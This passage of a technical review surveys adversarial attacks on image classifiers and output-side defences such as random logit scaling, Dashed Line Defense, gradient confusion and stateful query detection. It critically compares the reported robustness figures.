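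SignHunter's failure shows that avoiding gradients isn't enough. It changes every pixel by the same amount, and an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 spread evenly over 784 pixels allows only 0.07 each, well below the changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that the network was trained against. Square Attack can put much more of the budget into a small region, which the ℓ∞ training hadn't covered. Black-box attacks that estimate gradients from scores have a different problem, because even an accurate estimate doesn't help when the gradient itself is useless.

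Randomness in the victim model can favour the white-box attacker. Croce and Hein tested one randomised CIFAR-10 model with 82.4% clean accuracy. They averaged 20 gradients per step for Auto-PGD and 20 scores per proposed change for Square Attack, which they cut to 1,000 steps to save time. At ε = 8/255, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 48.8%, while Square Attack reduced it only to 78.6%. An evaluator who saw only the Square Attack result could have ranked this model among the most robust known.

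### Adaptive evaluation

The methods above all start from an understanding of the particular defence. An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs after the defence is complete, using everything the threat model allows them to know about it. If the designers change the defence in response, the evaluator has to design a new attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares this evaluation to the final test of a model on unseen data.

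The paper also recommends running many attacks and keeping the most successful one for each image. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 30% of images, but never on the same ones. Reporting either attack alone gives 70% accuracy, while combining them image by image gives 40%. A real attacker can try both on the same image, so 40% is the relevant figure.

AutoAttack sets step sizes and losses automatically, but it can't detect a rounding step in a defence or select a replacement for it. Even for randomised defences, Croce and Hein had to modify the attacks by hand. They left out FAB because its perturbations barely cross the decision boundary, so random variation can easily undo them. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Scionis and colleagues have since outperformed it under ℓ2 with combinations of minimum-norm attacks.

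Designers who test their own defences with adaptive attacks can also miss weaknesses, and other researchers have later broken several defences tested this way. Adversarial training has lasted better. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, say the method of Mądry and colleagues has consistently withstood adaptive evaluation. They attribute its limited use to the computation it requires. In their MNIST tests, AutoAttack reliably beat PGD even when they ran PGD with several configurations and thousands of steps.

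No number of failed attacks can prove a robustness claim, because a single successful one is enough to refute it. Defence designers therefore have a harder task than attackers, and a robustness figure is more credible when people with a reason to break the defence have tried and failed.

### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the leaderboard's results for 186 models and compared them with the best undefended classifiers.

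| Dataset and budget | Models | Average robust accuracy | Highest robust accuracy | That model's clean accuracy | Best undefended model's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

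CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The first row shows real progress over the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which has 44.0% accuracy under the same attack and budget. But even the best CIFAR-10 model gets about a quarter of images wrong under attack, and the best ImageNet model gets 38% wrong at half the CIFAR-10 budget. The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024.

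A stronger attack could lower any of these figures. RobustBench also tracks the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached on a model, which can be below the AutoAttack result. The models with the highest figures in the table particularly need an adaptive test. All four use MeanSparse, which makes a trained network's internal features sparser, and a change of this kind can flatten gradients.

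Some models come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a given budget can push their accuracy below a certain level. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proven minimum of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two numbers.

The figures also apply only to the stated norm and budget. The MNIST network resists ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, but its accuracy collapses under an ℓ2 budget of 3, so an owner can infer little about robustness in one norm from results in another.

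High robust accuracy also doesn't mean that a model sorts images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a generative model to make 1,008 images, on each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

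The average had to be close to 50%, because every choice agreed with one of the two classifiers and disagreed with the other. The result shows that none of the four was consistently closer to human judgement, but it doesn't measure how far they are from it in general. Reznik and colleagues have better evidence from 17 other RobustBench models that weren't used to make the images. On average, those models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

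## Can an owner block attacks by restricting or altering the model's outputs?

Adversarial training moves the victim's decision boundary so that fewer adversarial examples exist within the budget. Changing only what an attacker sees when querying the model leaves the boundary and all the adversarial examples in place, so this defence works only if the attacker can't find them. On the toy classifier, for example, the ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.03 changes the label whatever score the owner reports.

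The main attraction of an output defence is that an owner can add it to a finished model without adversarial training. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points out that adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and can lower clean accuracy on ImageNet by more than ten percentage points.

### Withholding or rounding scores

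The simplest option is to return only the label, which forces a score-based attacker to switch to a label-only attack. But honest users also lose the scores, which help them judge when the model is likely to be wrong. Returning scores for only the top few classes takes less away from users. Suya and colleagues note that Google Cloud Vision has tens of thousands of labels, and few customers would want a score for each. But returning the top few scores also protects the model less, since Square Attack needs only the top two.

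Owners can also round the scores. If the toy classifier's owner rounds to the nearest 0.2, the five readings that revealed its weights all become 0.2, and the estimated gradient is zero. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) argues that coarse rounding stops cross-entropy attacks this way, but not attacks that use the Carlini-Wagner loss. Its explanation isn't convincing for very small steps, because identical rounded outputs also give identical margins. Larger steps can still change the rounded score. The first useful move in the sign search lowered the toy score from 0.150 to 0.087, which the attacker would see as a drop from 0.2 to 0. Rounding to one bit per class amounts to returning only the label.

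### Random noise and the averaging argument

An owner can add fresh random noise to the model's output scores at every query. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019), a small amount of noise cut one black-box attack's success rate to 1%. However, a white-box attacker who averaged 100 samples got round the defence.

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each answer contains independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The sum of n answers has variance ns², so their average has variance s²/n and standard deviation

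s / √n

On the toy classifier, raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02. Noise with s = 0.05 hides this change from an attacker who queries the original and altered images once each. If the attacker queries each image 50 times, using 100 queries instead of 2, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the change becomes visible. If the owner doubles the noise, the attacker needs four times as many queries.

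Noise of this kind therefore makes an attack more expensive without preventing it, unless the attacker runs out of money or the owner cuts them off. This argument doesn't apply to a fixed alteration, because repeating a query returns the same altered score every time. But a fixed alteration misleads the attacker only if it differs between images, since a constant added to every score cancels out when the attacker compares two images. If it varies erratically between neighbouring images, it acts much like noise on attacks such as NES, which average over many nearby points.

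### Random logit scaling

*Random Logit Scaling*, by Hamid Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the logits by a random positive number m. Each query gets a new m, drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, or between 0.5 and 1,000 in a wider version. The largest logit remains the largest, so the label and the clean accuracy stay the same, but the ratio between any two class probabilities changes from pᵢ/pⱼ to (pᵢ/pⱼ)ᵐ.

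On the toy classifier's clean image, the true probability of the positive class is 54%. With m = 0.5 the attacker sees 52%, and with m = 10 they see 82%. Of two images, the one closer to the boundary can therefore appear farther from it.

The table gives results for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. Each cell shows the success rate followed by the average number of queries. The ZO-signSGD attack moves along the signs of an estimated gradient.

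| Attack | Undefended | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3%; 1,406 | 57.8%; 2,572 | 56.9%; 2,651 |
| Bandits | 99.6%; 428 | 54.2%; 433 | 27.5%; 21 |
| Square Attack | 100%; 74 | 59.6%; 188 | 48.5%; 14 |
| SignHunter | 100%; 314 | 24.5%; 84 | 21.4%; 104 |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2%; 1,615 | 51.8%; 2,134 | 48.5%; 2,100 |

Some of the averages fall because they cover only successful attacks. Against the wider version, Square Attack usually either succeeded almost immediately or failed. Dashtbani and colleagues also tested attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ0 budgets, and success rates fell for those too.

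The averaging argument applies here even though m doesn't have mean zero. The average of many scaled logits approaches 5.25 times the true logits, which ranks images in the same order. The standard deviation of m is about 52% of its mean, and averaging 100 values reduces this to about 5%. In a test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square Attack succeeded on 40.5% of images with one query per step, 55.5% with ten and 74.1% with 100. With 100 queries per step, successful attacks took 2,195 queries on average, compared with 115 on the undefended network. The cap of 10,000 queries limited these attacks to 100 steps, so an attacker with more queries would probably do better. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness.

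The defence makes the model's confidence scores less reliable. On the ResNet-18 with the narrower range, the expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0%.

### Dashed Line Defense

A fixed alteration avoids the averaging problem, but an attacker may be able to work out its pattern. Chen, Huang and colleagues' defence, AAA, reshapes the reported margin so that it often rises when the true margin falls. It kept a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 80.6% under 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training. This comparison favours AAA, because adversarial training also protects against attackers who have the weights. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found in *Dashed Line Defense* that AAA did much worse against attackers who knew about it. The accuracy of RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, fell from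 61.7% to 41.5% with one version of AAA and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the other.

Dashed Line Defense also alters the margin between the top two scores, but breaks its mapping into many short pieces. It divides the true margin L into intervals of length τ. If L lies in the interval that starts at B, the defence reports one of two values:

high: B + hτ + (1 − h)(L − B)

low: B + hτ − h(L − B)

Narrow alternating strips within each interval determine whether the high or low branch applies. A better adversarial candidate gets a lower reading on the high branch and a higher one on the low branch. The table shows four successively better candidates under Fu and colleagues' settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3.

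| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.95 | High | 3.87 |
| 2.85 | Low | 0.95 |
| 2.70 | High | 3.69 |
| 2.60 | Low | 1.02 |

An attack that accepts only lower readings moves to the second candidate and stops, because every better candidate in the interval has a higher reading. It can leave the interval only by making a single change that is large enough.

The reported margin never falls below zero, so the label and clean accuracy don't change. The reported confidence can change a lot, though. With two classes, the first two candidates both have a true confidence of about 95%, but the owner reports 98% for one and 72% for the other.

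Fu and colleagues prove that for a randomised version of the defence, an ordinary search succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − e)/e⌋, where p is the chance of the high branch and e limits how far one step can move the margin. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and e = 0.5, that limit is 1 in 2,048. But Square Attack uses its full perturbation budget from the start, so one step can move the margin a long way. This makes e large, and the bound then guarantees little protection.

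Fu and colleagues tested only Square Attack and its variants, on 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They don't report average query counts. The next table gives accuracy, so the attack's success rate is 100% minus that figure.

| Victim | Standard attack, undefended | Standard attack, defended | Best adapted attack, defended | Same adapted attack, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
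| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 72.3% | 60.9% | 58.1% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 76.4% | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% |

Fu and colleagues describe the fourth column as the result when attacker and defender both play optimally, but that holds only among the four variants they tried. The adapted attack also seems weak in itself, because the last column shows that it leaves an undefended network with nearly as much accuracy as a defended one. A stronger adapted attack might lower accuracy much further.

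The defence is deterministic because of the averaging argument. A randomised version performed almost identically in these tests, but an attacker who repeated a query would soon see both possible readings. Fu and colleagues say this takes five queries on average when the two readings are equally likely, but the correct figure is three.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also use a fixed alteration, but they choose it with the model's own gradients. For each query, the owner computes how every logit would change with every pixel. The owner then looks for a set of probabilities whose margin has a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true margin's gradient:

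minimise ⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩, with ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ 0.5

Here f and f̃ are the true and reported margins, and ŷ and ỹ are the true and reported probabilities. The attacker sees only ỹ. If the calculation would change the top class, the owner corrects the result, so clean accuracy stays the same. The exact problem is too hard to solve for each query, so the method assumes the altered logits respond to the pixels in the same way as the true ones.

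The next table covers untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 1,000 queries. The perturbation budgets are 0.05 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ2.

| Attack | Undefended | Random logit scaling | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4%; 112 | 47.3%; 91 | 30.7%; 11 |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 99.0%; 230 | 21.1%; 111 | 14.5%; 72 |
| Bandits, ℓ∞ | 98.0%; 186 | 25.1%; 24 | 28.1%; 99 |
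| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.8%; 466 | 12.8%; 269 | 4.2%; 21 |
| BruSLe, ℓ0 | 79.8%; 235 | 51.8%; 317 | 38.6%; 270 |

On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, gradient confusion reduced Square Attack's ℓ∞ success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, while AAA reduced it to 26.7%.

The theory explains these results only in part. One theorem gives an upper limit on the gradient's size after a given number of steps, but a looser limit doesn't prove that the attack is slower. A more useful theorem covers very small random steps, where the attacker wrongly accepts or rejects a step with probability θ/π, θ being the angle between the two gradients. Javeri and colleagues measured an average angle of 25° to 28° along attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, which gives a wrong decision about 15% of the time. A step along the reported gradient would also keep about 89% of its effect on the true margin. Angles of this size should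 slow an attack, but they don't account for such a large drop in success.

Javeri and colleagues tested two kinds of adapted attack on ViT-B/16, one of which averages repeated queries. The table gives success rates.

| Defence | Averaging | Other adapted attack | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

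Averaging over repeated queries can't help when the defense always returns the same output for the same input, so each repeat wastes a query. Against gradient confusion, both adapted attacks did worse than ordinary Square Attack, whose 33.8% should therefore count as the worst case. By that measure, gradient confusion is only 2.4 points better than random logit scaling, which is a small difference with 1,000 images.

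Gradient confusion adds about 15% to the time for each prediction and distorts the scores more than the other defences. On ImageNet, its absolute changes in probability added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random logit scaling and 0.28 for AAA. That exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities after solving the problem.

### Limiting queries and detecting attacks

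Charging for queries or capping them affects label-only attacks as well as score-based ones. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced SimBA, gives Google's price as $1.50 per thousand images. A price like this deters attacks that need many queries, such as the label-only targeted attack of Ilyas and colleagues, but an untargeted attack with DPAttack takes a median of 39 queries, which would cost about 6 cents. A cap would have to be very low to stop DPAttack, and an attacker can get around a per-account cap by using several accounts.

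Owners can instead try to detect query-based attacks, because these submit many near-copies of one image. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, computes short codes from pieces of each image and compares them with codes from all earlier queries, whichever account they came from. It also flags harmless sequences of similar images, such as stills from a security camera.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check. After finding a group of similar images, the method tests whether each score depends on earlier ones. An attack builds on the model's previous answers, so its scores tend to drift, whereas scores for camera stills should vary independently. In one test, Blacklight with its ImageNet settings flagged 96 of 100 sequences of stills, while the new method flagged none. Both flagged all 100 attack sequences.

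In a mixed stream of ImageNet queries, the new method had an average true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 6%, compared with 91% and 42% for Blacklight. Lee and colleagues define both rates as shares of the flagged queries, but those shares would have to add up to 100%. If 6% is instead the share of ordinary queries that were flagged, a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day would wrongly flag 60,000 of them. The test stream contained unusually many similar images, so the rate might be lower in practice.

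Detection took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, which is early enough to interrupt a long attack but often too late to stop the fastest untargeted ones. Lee and colleagues also ran two label-only attacks designed to avoid detection, with 50,000 queries per image. These succeeded on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images against Blacklight, and on none against the new method's similarity check. The tests used only 20 images per dataset, so a true success rate of 10% could easily have gone unnoticed.

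### Which attackers do these defences affect?

The table shows whether each defence makes an attack harder at each level of access. Adversarial training is included for comparison.

| Defence | Weights | Scores | Labels only | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding scores | No | Yes, leaves only labels | No | No |
| Rounding scores | No | Some attacks | No | No |
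| Random logit scaling | No | Yes, but averaging helps the attacker | No | No |
| Dashed Line Defense | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient confusion | No | Yes | No | No |
| Query limits | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detecting similar queries | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An attacker who finds the scores misleading can ignore them and use the labels. A defence that preserves labels therefore can't make a model harder to attack than returning only labels would. Chen, Huang and colleagues, and Dashtbani and colleagues, regard this as a minor gap because label-only attacks need thousands of queries. DPAttack no longer needs that many for untargeted attacks, and it would work equally well against any of the three 2026 defences because the labels would be the same.

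The case for altering scores is stronger for targeted attacks, which still need many queries when the attacker sees only labels. If the service also charges for queries, limits them or watches for similar ones, even a modest increase in the number needed can make an attack too expensive or expose it. Altered scores are also more useful to customers than no scores, if they don't need precise confidence values. These measures don't affect a transfer attack that uses a public surrogate.

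Restricting or altering outputs gives no protection once the model's weights are published. Anyone with a copy can leave out the code that alters the scores, compute the true gradient and run as many queries as they like without the owner seeing them. The same applies if a service puts an output defence around someone else's published model and the attacker recognises the model. In both cases, only a change to the classifier itself, such as adversarial training, still makes the attack harder.
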